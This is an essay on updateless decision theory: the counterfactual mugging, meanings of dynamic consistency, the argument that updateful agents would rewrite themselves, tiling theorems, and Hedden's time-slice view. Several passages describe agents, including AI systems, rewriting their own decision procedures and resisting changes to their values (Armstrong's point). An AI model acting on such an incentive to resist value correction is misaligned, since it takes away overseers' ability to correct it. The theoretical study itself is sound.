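# Updatelessness, dynamic consistency and commitment to a fixed prior and utility

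## Plans, updating and the counterfactual mugging

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning anything that acts on beliefs and preferences, should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will bring about. Updatelessness concerns choices over time, where an agent can form a plan, learn something, and then no longer want to follow the plan. An updateless agent follows the plan that was best according to its initial beliefs. An updateful agent chooses each action using its current beliefs, which take into account everything it has observed. The two act alike in most ordinary problems, so the debate relies heavily on a few artificial problems in which they act differently.

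### Beliefs, plans and decision trees

Siniscalchi's *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (2010) describes a small betting problem that is enough to set out the debate. An urn holds 90 balls. Suppose 40 are amber, 20 blue and 30 green, and someone will draw one. Before the draw, the agent chooses between a safe ticket, which pays 50 cents if the ball is amber or blue, and a waiting ticket. The waiting ticket pays nothing if the ball is green. Otherwise, the agent learns only that the ball is not green, and then bets on amber or blue for a prize of $1.

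The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it takes account of the observation. Here these are 4/9 for amber, 2/9 for blue and 3/9 for green. On hearing "not green", an updateful agent conditions, which means it rules out green and rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to one. This gives 2/3 for amber and 1/3 for blue. The general formula is P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives this as the standard Bayesian rule for learning. It requires that when an agent becomes certain of something it had given a positive probability, its new degrees of belief should equal its old ones conditional on that thing.

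Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If the agent values each dollar equally, the safe ticket is worth 60/90 × $0.50, or about 33 cents. Waiting and then betting on amber is worth about 44 cents, and waiting and then betting on blue is worth about 22 cents.

A decision tree represents such a problem as forking paths. The agent chooses the path at some forks, and chance determines it at others. A policy is a plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, including those it will never make. Demski's *Understanding Trust* represents a policy as a function π from observations to actions, where each observation has its own set of available actions.

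In the urn problem, the agent's early and late judgments agree. Beforehand, the best policy is to wait and bet on amber, and once the agent hears "not green", amber is still the better bet, worth 67 cents against 33. The value of a policy at the start is a sum over branches, and the "not green" branch contributes its probability, 2/3, times the value the agent will calculate when it gets there. Conditioning divides that contribution by 2/3, which cannot change the order of the two bets. Siniscalchi states the general result that if an agent updates by conditioning and its attitude to risk stays the same, then whatever is optimal at a later point is also optimal as seen from any earlier point. The converse also holds if the later point has positive probability.

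All this takes for granted that what the agent receives on one branch does not depend on what it would have done on another.

### The counterfactual mugging

Omega, an honest being who is very good at predicting what people do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing back. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives the agent $1,000 if so and nothing if not. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the $100.

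Before the toss, the policy of paying was worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450,

and the policy of refusing was worth $0. After the agent sees heads and conditions on it, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0. The ranking has flipped, although the agent has made no mistake in its updating and wants exactly what it wanted before.

Let *a* be what the agent does on heads. Before the coin is tossed, the value of its policy is ½ × (payoff on heads, given *a*) + ½ × (payoff on tails, given *a*). Both terms depend on *a*, whereas in the urn problem each branch's term depended only on the action taken on that branch. Conditioning on heads removes the tails term, which contained the entire benefit of paying, so the agent's preference reverses.

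Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the work on updatelessness has appeared. In his version the request came on tails and the reward was $10,000, so paying had an expected value of $4,950 before the toss. A commenter noted that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported an earlier version, by Korff, in 2007. Nesov ruled out several simple reasons to pay. The agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed, so it could not have signed a contract that would fine it for refusing. The game never repeats. He also asks the reader to assume that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the branches of a many-worlds universe, so that almost no other copies of the agent collect the reward.

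Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is fallible. If Omega predicts correctly with probability *q*, whether the agent would pay or refuse, the paying policy is worth 500*q* − 50 dollars and the refusing policy 500(1 − *q*), so paying is better beforehand whenever *q* is above 0.55. The result is more sensitive to who else the agent might have met. Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a counterpart to Omega who rewards exactly those people who would have refused. If the agent starts out with probability *p* of meeting this counterpart, who pays refusers $1,000, and 1 − *p* of meeting Omega, then paying is worth 450(1 − *p*) and refusing 1,000*p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent, so even someone who evaluates whole policies needs to know the agent's prior before recommending payment.

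The two best-known decision theories, causal and evidential, both recommend refusing to pay in the one-off game, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* states. A causal decision theorist weighs only what an act would cause, while an evidential decision theorist weighs what it would be evidence for, given everything already known. Once the agent knows the coin landed heads, paying would neither cause a $1,000 prize nor be evidence of one.

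### What an updateless agent does

An updateless agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, even after it has observed which branch it is in. So it pays. Wei Dai proposed the theory that gave the idea its name, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it out as a procedure. Before any input arrives, the agent goes through every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs and computes

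EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

where the sum runs over the possible histories *E* of the world, *U*(*E*) is the utility of a history, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the weight the agent gives that history on the supposition that it implements *f*. Call the winner *f*\*. When an input *X* comes in, the agent looks up *f*\*(*X*) and does that. It has no need to calculate any more expected utilities.

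The name is a little misleading, because an updateless agent does respond to what it observes. In the urn problem it waits for the news and then bets on amber, as anyone else would, because that policy had the highest value at the start. It uses its observations to determine which action the policy prescribes, but not to change the weights it used to compare policies.

Dai's first formulation had the agent score single actions by the prior, and he later changed it to score whole mappings. A small coordination game shows why. Someone shows the agent a coin and offers it a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have answered differently had the coin shown its other side. If the agent considers each case separately and believes it would say "$10" in the other case, its best answer in this one is also "$10". If it chooses both answers together, it says "$20" in both cases and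 gets $20.

### Three meanings of dynamic consistency

People who favour updatelessness often begin by criticising other views on the grounds that an agent is dynamically inconsistent if it would have welcomed a binding promise to pay but then refuses to pay. This criticism is hard to assess because "dynamic consistency" can refer to several different properties.

One is *plan adherence*: the agent never departs from a plan it has adopted. Another is *preference agreement*: the agent ranks its possible continuations from a given point in the tree the same way before and after it learns that it has reached that point. Siniscalchi has this property in mind, and conditioning secures it in the urn problem. A third is *self-endorsement*: the agent would not replace its own decision procedure even if it could. Demski works on a close relative of self-endorsement under the name "tiling", roughly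 the question of when an agent would want its later selves and successors to reason as it does.

Even when an agent learns nothing relevant between its choices, the case Schwarz considers in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, dynamic consistency can be formulated in two ways. On one formulation, any plan that is rational to choose must also be rational to carry out at each step. On the more common one, the rest of the plan must only remain rational to choose once the agent has carried out the first part. Schwarz describes a betting game with a predictor in which a version of causal decision theory satisfies the common formulation, yet the agent cannot rationally carry out the only plan it could rationally choose. An agent that could bind its later choices in this game would do better not to.

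How an agent scores on adherence, agreement and self-endorsement depends on how it plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the main approaches through Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens and knows that their song will make him want to stay. He most wants to sail past unrestrained and get home. A naive agent assumes that it can follow any path through the decision tree and sets off on the best one, so a naive Ulysses leaves his hands free and never reaches Ithaca. A sophisticated agent works backwards, predicting what its later selves will choose and adopting only plans they will carry out, so a sophisticated Ulysses has the crew tie him to the mast. Siniscalchi quotes the economist Strotz, who says that such a planner picks "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow".

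Resolute choice means adopting the best plan and carrying it out even when a fresh evaluation would favour something else. Ulysses is a poor example because the Sirens' song changes what he wants, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, resolute choice differs from sophisticated choice only under conditions that his case does not meet. The counterfactual mugging is a better test because the agent's desires do not change.

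Suppose, then, that the agent hears about Omega's game before the toss and has time to plan.

| Agent | What it does on heads | Plan adherence | Preference agreement | Self-endorsement before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to pay, then refuses | No | No | Yes, but only because it wrongly expects to pay |
| Sophisticated | Plans to refuse, and refuses | Yes | No | No |
| Resolute | Plans to pay, and pays | Yes | No, if its preferences are its fresh evaluations | Yes |
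| Updateless | Pays | Yes | Yes, because it ranks policies only by its prior | Yes |

The sophisticated agent matters most for the complaint that refusing to pay is inconsistent. It foresees that it would keep its money on heads, concludes that paying on heads is not a feasible plan, and plans to refuse. When the coin lands heads, it refuses as planned. If "dynamic consistency" means sticking to one's plans, an agent can therefore turn Omega down and be perfectly consistent. People often overlook this when they argue for paying.

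It does not get the sophisticated agent off altogether. Before the toss the agent would rather that its later self paid, and after heads it would rather not. One might wonder whether it truly *wants* to commit itself, given that it regards an unaided resolution to pay as futile. Siniscalchi has a way to settle this sort of question, which is to look at how the agent ranks whole decision trees. Give it the choice between the mugging as it stands and the same game with the option of refusing removed. It values the first at $0 and the second at $450, so it would give up anything less than $450 to have the option taken away. By the same reasoning it would rewrite itself, if it could, into an agent that pays. It therefore lacks self-endorsement. (If it is a causal decision theorist, the offer has to reach it before Omega makes the prediction. Afterwards nothing it does can affect what Omega has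 predicted.)

It is much less clear whether that is a defect. One could define consistency as never having a use for a commitment device, which means always acting as one's resolute counterpart would. The sophisticated agent is then inconsistent by definition, but the definition doesn't explain why a rational agent must be consistent in this sense. Resolute choice has its own difficulty, shown in the table under preference agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what it could mean to choose against one's own preferences for the sake of an earlier plan. If the agent cares about keeping to its plans, the description of the outcomes should include that concern, and the agent then simply prefers to keep to the plan.

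The updateless agent avoids this particular difficulty because it never makes the fresh evaluation. Unlike the resolute agent, it also does not need an earlier plan. In Nesov's original problem, the agent hears of the game too late to have planned anything, so a resolute agent has no plan to follow. The updateless agent still pays, because it follows the policy its prior favours, whether or not it adopted that policy earlier.

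The central question is whether consistency over time, in any sense that a rational agent should care about, requires the agent to fix one prior and one utility function and use them to choose its whole policy. Defenders of updatelessness say it does, because any other agent will at some point have reason to bind or rewrite itself. Opponents hold that a later self should consider only what it now knows and what can still happen, and is not bound by a plan it made when it knew less. Others accept the updateless agent's reasons for paying but object to keeping the prior fixed. An agent's initial beliefs may leave out possibilities it had not thought of or mathematical facts it had not worked out, such as the digit of pi that Omega could have used instead of a coin. On this view, the agent should follow the policy it ought to have adopted at the start, judged by a prior it has since improved.

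## The case for one policy chosen under one prior and one utility function

The main argument for updatelessness starts from what an updateful agent would do to itself if it had the chance. Wei Dai, Vladimir Nesov and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed it piecemeal from 2009 onwards. By 2015 two researchers at that institute, Soares and Fallenstein, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, were counting the choice of whole policies as one of two recent insights into decision theory. The most compact statement comes from someone who doubts the argument. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, where UDT stands for updateless decision theory, debates an imaginary Interlocutor who holds that any agent that updates has a reason to stop. None of these people numbers the steps, but between them they supply the following:

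1. An agent that updates will sometimes want to bind its later self to an action that the later self would not choose.
2. If such an agent could rewrite its own decision procedure, it would.
3. The procedure it would write follows whichever policy is best by its prior.
4. So an agent with no reason to rewrite itself already follows that policy, and nothing has to bind it.

### From wanting to be bound to not needing it

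LessWrong's encyclopaedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* defines an agent as dynamically inconsistent if, given an early opportunity to commit to a decision, it would in some cases strictly prefer a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. By this standard, a form of self-endorsement, even the sophisticated agent that refuses Omega as planned is inconsistent.

A causal decision theorist wants to be bound only until Omega has examined it, whereas an evidential decision theorist wants to be bound until it learns how the coin landed. Some updateful agents never want to be bound. Suppose Omega predicts by simulating the agent being told "heads". An agent that hears "heads" may then be the real one, or it may be the simulated one in a world where the coin landed tails. If it finds these equally likely and cares about the real agent's money, paying has an expected value of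 $450 under its current beliefs, so even a causal decision theorist pays. But this depends on how Omega makes its predictions, and the argument requires only that an updateful agent would want to be bound in some cases.

An agent that wants to be bound comes to want to be rewritten, because it may have no other way to bind itself. Nesov deliberately ruled out the other ways in *Counterfactual Mugging*, so that only the agent's "ritual of cognition", the way it thinks, determines whether Omega gets the $100. An agent that wants a different result has to think differently. One commenter made the same point in everyday terms, saying that if you want to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens, then you had better do X when Y happens.

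Another commenter offered a case without a superhuman predictor. A company sells lottery tickets at $100 each for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. You never agreed to anything, and paying Bob gets you nothing back from the lottery. One reader replied that you owed him the money, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that you have a long relationship with Bob to protect, and that he might have given you the winnings whether or not you would have covered the loss. I would not rely heavily on this example to support Omega's case, since those differences may explain why paying Bob seems right.

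The Interlocutor says that an agent that updates faces "an incentive to modify into updatelessness". This could matter in practice for artificial agents. LessWrong notes that a dynamically inconsistent AI system would have an incentive to modify itself, and that such modification is risky. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, also treats the absence of such an incentive as a general test of rationality, because a decision theory that recommends switching to a different one is in some sense inconsistent. The paper calls this test rather strict. Causal decision theory fails it in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller, visible prize behind.

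Dai's approach makes it look almost trivial to work out what the agent would write. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, with access to its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must return an output, and "run S" is no answer because the question is what S should have been. A comment under the post suggests the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". The agent should return the output that its creator would have listed for X, given the time and computing power to write a table of the best output for every possible input. A creator who fills in such a table before the coin toss will write "pay" in the row for heads, since that entry raises the value of the whole table by $450.

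An agent that rewrites itself partway through its life is in a different position from a creator. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (Stastny, 2023) calls the result of such a rewrite "Son of X", where X is the updateful theory the agent started with. Son of X's commitments depend on what X endorsed at the time of the rewrite. Suppose the coin lands heads on Tuesday, and an evidential decision theorist already knows this when it first thinks of rewriting itself on Wednesday. After the rewrite, it will pay in future muggings but not in this one, because by its Wednesday beliefs paying in this one is worth −$100.

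This is a gap in the third premise. In Nesov's original problem, an agent that first considers rewriting itself when it hears of the game no longer has a reason to become one that pays. The argument applies to his case only if the agent was already updateless, either because someone built it that way or because it had rewritten itself earlier for general reasons. Dai's updateless decision theory recommends paying because it uses the commitment the agent would have made before observing anything. An older version of the LessWrong entry contrasts it with Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which uses the commitment the agent would have made given everything it has observed so far, and so does not recommend paying.

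The last step also needs the assumption that a rational agent should have no reason to rewrite itself. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni denies that a later self should judge success from any perspective except its own.

### When updating makes a difference

The argument would have little interest if updateful and updateless agents disagreed everywhere, or nowhere. One can work out exactly when they do. Take a set of observations of which the agent will make exactly one. Let *p*(*o*) be the prior probability of observation *o*, and let *U*(*o*, π) be the expected utility in that branch if the agent's policy is π. Then

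EU(π) = Σ *p*(*o*) × *U*(*o*, π).

Now assume that the policy does not affect the probabilities of the branches, and that the utility in each branch depends only on the action taken there. *U*(*o*, π) becomes *U*(*o*, π(*o*)), and

EU(π) = Σ *p*(*o*) × *U*(*o*, π(*o*)).

Each action now appears in only one term of the sum, so the best policy can be found by choosing the best action for each observation separately. An updateful agent makes this choice when it observes *o* and maximises *U*(*o*, *a*), so it carries out the best policy without considering policies at all.

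If an action also affects what happens in other branches, the sum no longer separates. Switching from one action to another at *o* changes the value of the policy by

*p*(*o*) × (change in branch *o*) + Σ *p*(*o*′) × (change in branch *o*′),

where the sum runs over the other branches. An updateful agent that has seen *o* considers only the change in branch *o*. An updateless agent considers the whole expression. They choose differently when the effect on the other branches points the opposite way and is large enough to outweigh the effect on this one.

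In the counterfactual mugging, switching from refusing to paying gains $450 in expectation over both outcomes of the coin, but the updateful agent counts only the $100 loss on heads. If the coin lands heads with probability *h*, the updateless agent pays when 1,000(1 − *h*) > 100*h*, or *h* < 10/11, while the updateful agent refuses whatever the value of *h*.

The assumption about the probabilities of the branches can also fail by itself. In an example from LessWrong, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Say a theft costs her $50 and retaliating costs her another $200. Bob steals with probability 0.9 if she would let it go, and with probability 0.05 if she would retaliate. A policy of letting it go has an expected value of 0.9 × (−$50) = −$45, and a policy of retaliating has an expected value of 0.05 × (−$250) = −$12.50. Once Bob has stolen, though, retaliating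 leaves her $250 down instead of $50. Her action after a theft doesn't affect her payoff in the other branch, but her policy affects how likely each branch is. Standard game theory rules out her threat by requiring subgame perfection, which means that a plan must be optimal from every point in the game onwards. Updateless decision theory drops that condition. With the other numbers unchanged, Alice should follow through as long as Bob's probability of stealing from someone who would retaliate is below 18 per cent.

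Demski and his co-authors use the same kind of sum to explain when an updateless agent acts as if it had updated. Its choice in this branch must have a negligible effect on the utilities of the other branches and on the probability of every branch. The Interlocutor relies on this in the 2024 dialogue when he insists that an updateless agent departs from the best play in its own part of the tree only for a good reason.

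*Understanding Trust* illustrates the point with a version of the mugging in which Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega shows the agent several practice tosses before the one that counts. How the agent should use this evidence depends on how Omega decides whether to give the reward on tails. If Omega bases that decision on what the agent would have done on heads after seeing these same practice tosses, the agent should estimate the bias from them and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11, just as if it had updated on the tosses.

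Suppose instead that Omega pays out with a probability equal to the agent's overall probability of paying, across all the practice tosses it might have seen. Now the agent should pay no matter which tosses it saw. If the reward is $1,000 and the agent pays after seeing a set of practice tosses with prior probability *e*, it raises the chance of the reward by *e*. Under the prior, the coin that counts has an even chance of landing tails, so the expected gain is 500*e* dollars. The expected cost is at most 100*e* dollars, even if the tosses make heads nearly certain. The agent has the same evidence in both versions, but it should use that evidence only in the version where Omega uses it too.

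Dai gives an example in which the updateless agent ends up reasoning like any Bayesian. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. It scores the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. Each score depends only on the prediction made after the draws so far, so the agent can choose the best prediction for each history separately. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those remaining, which is 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. This earns a total of about −7.98 however the balls come out, because there are 252 equally likely orders of colours and log₂(1/252) is about −7.98. An agent that ignored the draws and always said one half would score −10.

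### Whether an updateless agent learns

Dai's urn already partly answers the common objection that an agent which never revises its prior must refuse to learn, or even be afraid of information. Yudkowsky has replied that this misdescribes updatelessness. For an updateless agent, he says, learning means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted in that branch. It should never need to stay ignorant of anything. The one exception he allows is when another agent specifically punishes it for having learned something, and makes itself worse off by doing so.

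His reply fits the mathematics. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes a theorem that holds for the standard decision theory of L. J. Savage when agents learn by conditioning. Judged by the prior, making an informed decision is always at least as good as making an uninformed one. If a problem separates, it is easy to see why. The informed agent gets the best action for each observation, while the uninformed agent has to use one action for all of them:

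Σ *p*(*o*) × max *U*(*o*, *a*) ≥ max Σ *p*(*o*) × *U*(*o*, *a*).

In the counterfactual mugging, an updateful agent has a reason to avoid information. An evidential decision theorist, for instance, would pay to answer Omega before learning how the coin landed. An updateless agent has no such reason, because a new observation gives it more policies to choose from and it can still choose any policy that ignores the observation. The value of its best policy therefore cannot fall, except in the case Yudkowsky identifies, where others treat the agent differently for having looked.

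Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness, accepts that updateless agents learn in this sense. But he worries that the agent uses its prior to decide which information to act on, so a poor prior can lead it to ignore the information that would have shown the prior to be poor. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't remove this worry, because reacting as one's past self would have wanted is only as good as the past self's judgment.

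### Why the prior and the utility function stay fixed

Changing either the prior or the utilities changes the sum that an updateless agent maximises, so a different policy may maximise it. Soto remarks that updating on the coin is not so different from changing the agent's utility function. When it updates, the agent goes from trying to do well in two worlds to trying to do well in only one.

The comparison can be made exact. Let *p*ᵢ be the old weight on world *i*, *q*ᵢ the new one and *U*ᵢ the utility there. If no *p*ᵢ is zero, then

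Σ *q*ᵢ × *U*ᵢ = Σ *p*ᵢ × (*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) × *U*ᵢ.

An agent that changes its weight on each world *i* from *p*ᵢ to *q*ᵢ ranks policies exactly as it would if it had kept its old weights and multiplied the utility in each world by *q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ. For example, conditioning on a fair coin landing heads has the same effect as doubling the utility in the heads world and multiplying the utility in the tails world by zero. Before the toss, the agent has as much reason to prevent this change as to prevent someone from tampering with its values.

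Dai's formulation hardly separates the prior from the utility function. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent has preferences about how a set of programs will run, each of which might be the universe. If its preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, a probability distribution over programs and a utility function for each program can together represent them. In the general case, there is only a utility function over whole lists of outcomes, with one outcome for each program. On this view, the prior is part of what the agent cares about. *Understanding Trust* makes a related comparison to utilitarianism: an updateless agent maximises total welfare across its possible selves, so the self who gets the bad coin toss accepts a loss to benefit the other.

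People whose utilities change over time give a more familiar example. LessWrong describes hyperbolic discounters, who value a reward in inverse proportion to its delay. They value $100 in one week the same as $200 in two weeks, but they value $200 in 53 weeks almost twice as much as $100 in 52 weeks. This preference for the larger sum weakens as the dates approach, and it reverses when the smaller reward is less than a week away. A hyperbolic discounter who foresees this has a reason to lock in the $200 now. An exponential discounter multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor for each week of delay, so their preference between the two sums never changes and they have no such reason to commit.

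In *Motivated Value Selection*, a paper about agents that are supposed to learn their values as they go, Armstrong (2015) points out that agents with most values would try to prevent further changes to those values. An agent that wants something can usually expect to get less of it if it stops wanting it. This is why the argument has to fix the utility function along with the prior. An agent that expected its utility function to change would want to bind its later self, just as an updateful agent does before the coin toss.

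The Interlocutor also argues that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior, because the prior is the most accurate description of reality it can give. He cites Ben Levinstein's work on valuing beliefs by the decisions they will lead to. An agent that rates possible beliefs this way tends to rate its own highest. In the mugging, for example, suppose an agent thinks the coin is fair and someone offers it a new prior on which heads has probability 0.95. With the new prior, the agent would refuse to pay, because 0.95 is above 10/11. By its present prior, accepting the offer would therefore lose it $450 in expectation.

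Demski replies in the dialogue that this holds only if the agent can write out the alternative beliefs in full. Alice may believe that Bob's opinions are more accurate than hers because he has seen more, or that her own later opinions will be, without knowing what any of those opinions are. The Interlocutor accepts this but thinks it is harmless. When Alice finds out what Bob believes, she can treat it as one more observation and use her original prior to decide how to act on it, so she never has to replace the prior. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* doubted the starting assumption that priors are simply subjective, and suggested that working out what they should be is a task for philosophy. If that is right, an agent might have a reason to correct its prior that doesn't depend on any observation.

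### What has been proved

In August 2024 Demski called the claim that every departure from updatelessness gives an agent a reason to rewrite itself "only a conjecture", because he knew of no theorem showing that an updateless agent would not rewrite itself. Seven months later *Understanding Trust* set out to provide one. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had published such a theorem for updateless decision theory before.

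The paper studies tiling. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time, so they repeat from one moment to the next like tiles across a floor. The paper defines tiling through trust. It splits an agent into the moments at which the agent makes single decisions, and one moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. Trust is always relative to a particular set of possible modifications.

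Earlier work on tiling dealt with agents that must prove their actions are good before taking them. Löb's theorem implies, roughly, that a consistent proof system cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true, so such an agent has difficulty trusting a successor that relies on the same system. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that this obstacle does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents tile.

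In the formal model, some actions modify the agent by forcing its policy to take particular actions at particular observations. Each of these self-modifications has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits. Replacing every self-modification with its counterpart, and building the forced actions into the policy directly, gives an "effective policy" that behaves identically without modifying the agent.

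The simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, the version of the theory that chooses a whole policy at once. Its one assumption is *policy fairness*, which means that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective behaviour. Any self-modifying policy therefore has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which involves no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

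The authors do not find this very satisfying, because one calculation settles the entire policy and the agent never has to trust itself at another time. They want a result that respects what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust its later self without predicting exactly what that self will do. So they turn to Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, which uses the prior to score one action at a time. An agent using UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself, as in the choice between $10 and $20, so the authors have to assume that such failures don't occur. Their first theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good. They call this assumption bold and unjustifiable.

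A more careful theorem for UDT 1.0 has five assumptions. Imagine that the robot, on making one observation, considers soldering its circuits so that it will do *b* on making another. The proof goes as follows:

1. Soldering is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder, on the supposition that the robot will do *b* anyway. (This is a finer version of the fairness assumption. A separate assumption limits each self-modification to one other observation and forbids it from forcing further modifications.)
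2. That is worth no more than the best pair of actions for the two observations, with no self-modification at the first.
3. The robot expects to do at least as well as that best pair if it takes the best ordinary action now and, later, whatever its own calculation of the best pair tells it to do.
4. The later half of the best pair is also what UDT 1.0 would choose at the later observation by itself.
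5. The robot is already certain that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 chooses, so supposing this adds nothing. Soldering is therefore no better than the best ordinary action.

The result is an advance on the theorem for UDT 1.1 because the robot never needs to know which action it will take later. An appendix proves a variant with somewhat different assumptions about coordination and about how well the agent expects its own choices to turn out.

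The proofs are short and complete given their assumptions, but the authors call them "mathematical sketches" and acknowledge their weaknesses. The limits on self-modification are severe. The agent must assign probabilities to its own expectations, which is difficult to do without contradiction. The third step nearly violates the Vingean principle, since it is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The authors have no theorem yet for agents that are uncertain about mathematics as well as about the world.

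The theorems' fairness assumptions concern what the agent expects, so they restrict its prior as well as its environment. An agent whose prior gives enough weight to worlds that reward self-modification for its own sake does not satisfy them. The theorems therefore don't rule out Demski's other reply to the Interlocutor, that an agent with a very broad prior would probably rewrite itself out of ignorance. The proof for UDT 1.1 also works for any prior and utility function that satisfy policy fairness, however foolish, so an agent's stability is not evidence that its prior is good.

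More importantly, the theorems show that updateless agents have no reason to rewrite themselves under certain conditions, while the argument concludes the converse, that agents with no reason to rewrite themselves are updateless. The support for that conclusion still comes from cases like the mugging, where an updateful agent would want to bind itself. An updateful agent would also have no reason to rewrite itself if it were certain to face only problems that separate, but it could hardly be certain of that in a world where others can predict what it will do.

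## The case that a later self is not bound by an earlier plan

Brian Hedden rejects the assumption, made in the argument for updatelessness, that a person before and after a coin toss is a single agent whose choices ought to fit together. In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), he argues that, as far as rationality is concerned, two time-slices of one person (the person at two different moments) are related in the same way as two different people. On his view, what is rational for someone at a given moment depends on their state of mind at that moment.

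Hedden considers an apparent counterexample, a physicist called Fickle Frank who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times in a day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, but a group of physicists who disagree about the same question does not. Hedden thinks this is because the physicists have different evidence, whereas Frank's morning and afternoon selves have the same evidence. On his view, if the physicists shared all their evidence, they would have to agree too.

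Hedden's view has two parts. According to *Synchronicity*, a person's past and future attitudes do not directly affect what she should think now, although they can matter indirectly, for instance through what she remembers. According to *Impartiality*, she should treat the opinions of her past and future selves as she would anyone else's.

Hedden supports both with puzzles about personal identity. In one, a machine in New York scans a woman, vaporises her and builds two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers dispute whether she has become both duplicates, one of them or neither. We can work out what the duplicate in Los Angeles should believe without settling this dispute, because her present evidence is enough. The usual rule of conditioning tells a person to start from her own earlier probabilities, so it can't be applied until someone decides whose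 earlier probabilities are hers. Hedden also argues for Synchronicity on the grounds that being rational means thinking sensibly from one's own perspective, which he takes to consist of one's present mental state.

Instead of the usual rule, Hedden proposes that each time-slice condition the one rational prior on all the evidence it has now. He gives only a preliminary defence of the claim that there is exactly one such prior. If a person only gains evidence and never loses any, her beliefs will change as ordinary conditioning requires. If she forgets something, her beliefs will not change that way, but Hedden does not count that as irrational.

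Hedden's agent therefore uses a single prior all its life but is still updateful, so fixing the prior is not enough to make an agent updateless. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent conditions its prior on heads and refuses to pay.

Synchronicity and Impartiality do not, however, rule out updatelessness. The duplicate in Los Angeles could follow the rule "do what the best policy under the rational prior prescribes for your present observation" without knowing who she used to be. The two principles do rule out the resolute agent's reason for paying, which is that it made a plan yesterday. An argument for refusing Omega needs the further premise that a person should judge her actions, as well as her beliefs, by everything she now knows, but *Time-Slice Rationality* deals only with beliefs.

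### Losses that two selves bring about together

A common objection is that an agent whose selves do not coordinate will predictably lose money. Hedden answers it using the standard example. An agent assigns probability 0.5 to a statement E, and probability 0.75 to a hypothesis H given E. If it learns E, it will instead assign H probability 0.65, which violates conditioning. A bookmaker offers the agent one cent to take Bets 1 and 2 now, and another cent to take Bet 3 if E turns out to be true. The agent regards each bet as fair when it accepts it, so the added cent makes each deal attractive.

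| | E false | E and H true | E true, H false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $0 | +$25 | −$75 |
| Bet 2 | −$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Bet 3 | Not offered | −$35 | +$65 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

The agent loses $5, less a cent or two, whatever happens. Hedden compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. When E is true, the earlier self and the later self each gain by accepting their own deal, yet both would prefer that neither had accepted. Few people conclude that two prisoners who betray each other are irrational, and Hedden says the two selves are not irrational either. The selves care about each other, as prisoners may not, but they disagree about which bets will pay. Calling their joint loss irrational assumes that selves must coordinate in a way that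 separate people need not, which is the point in dispute.

The counterfactual mugging is an easier case for Hedden than the bets, because the self that sees heads and refuses Omega gets the better of the two results still open to it. With the bets, both selves end up worse off by their own standards.

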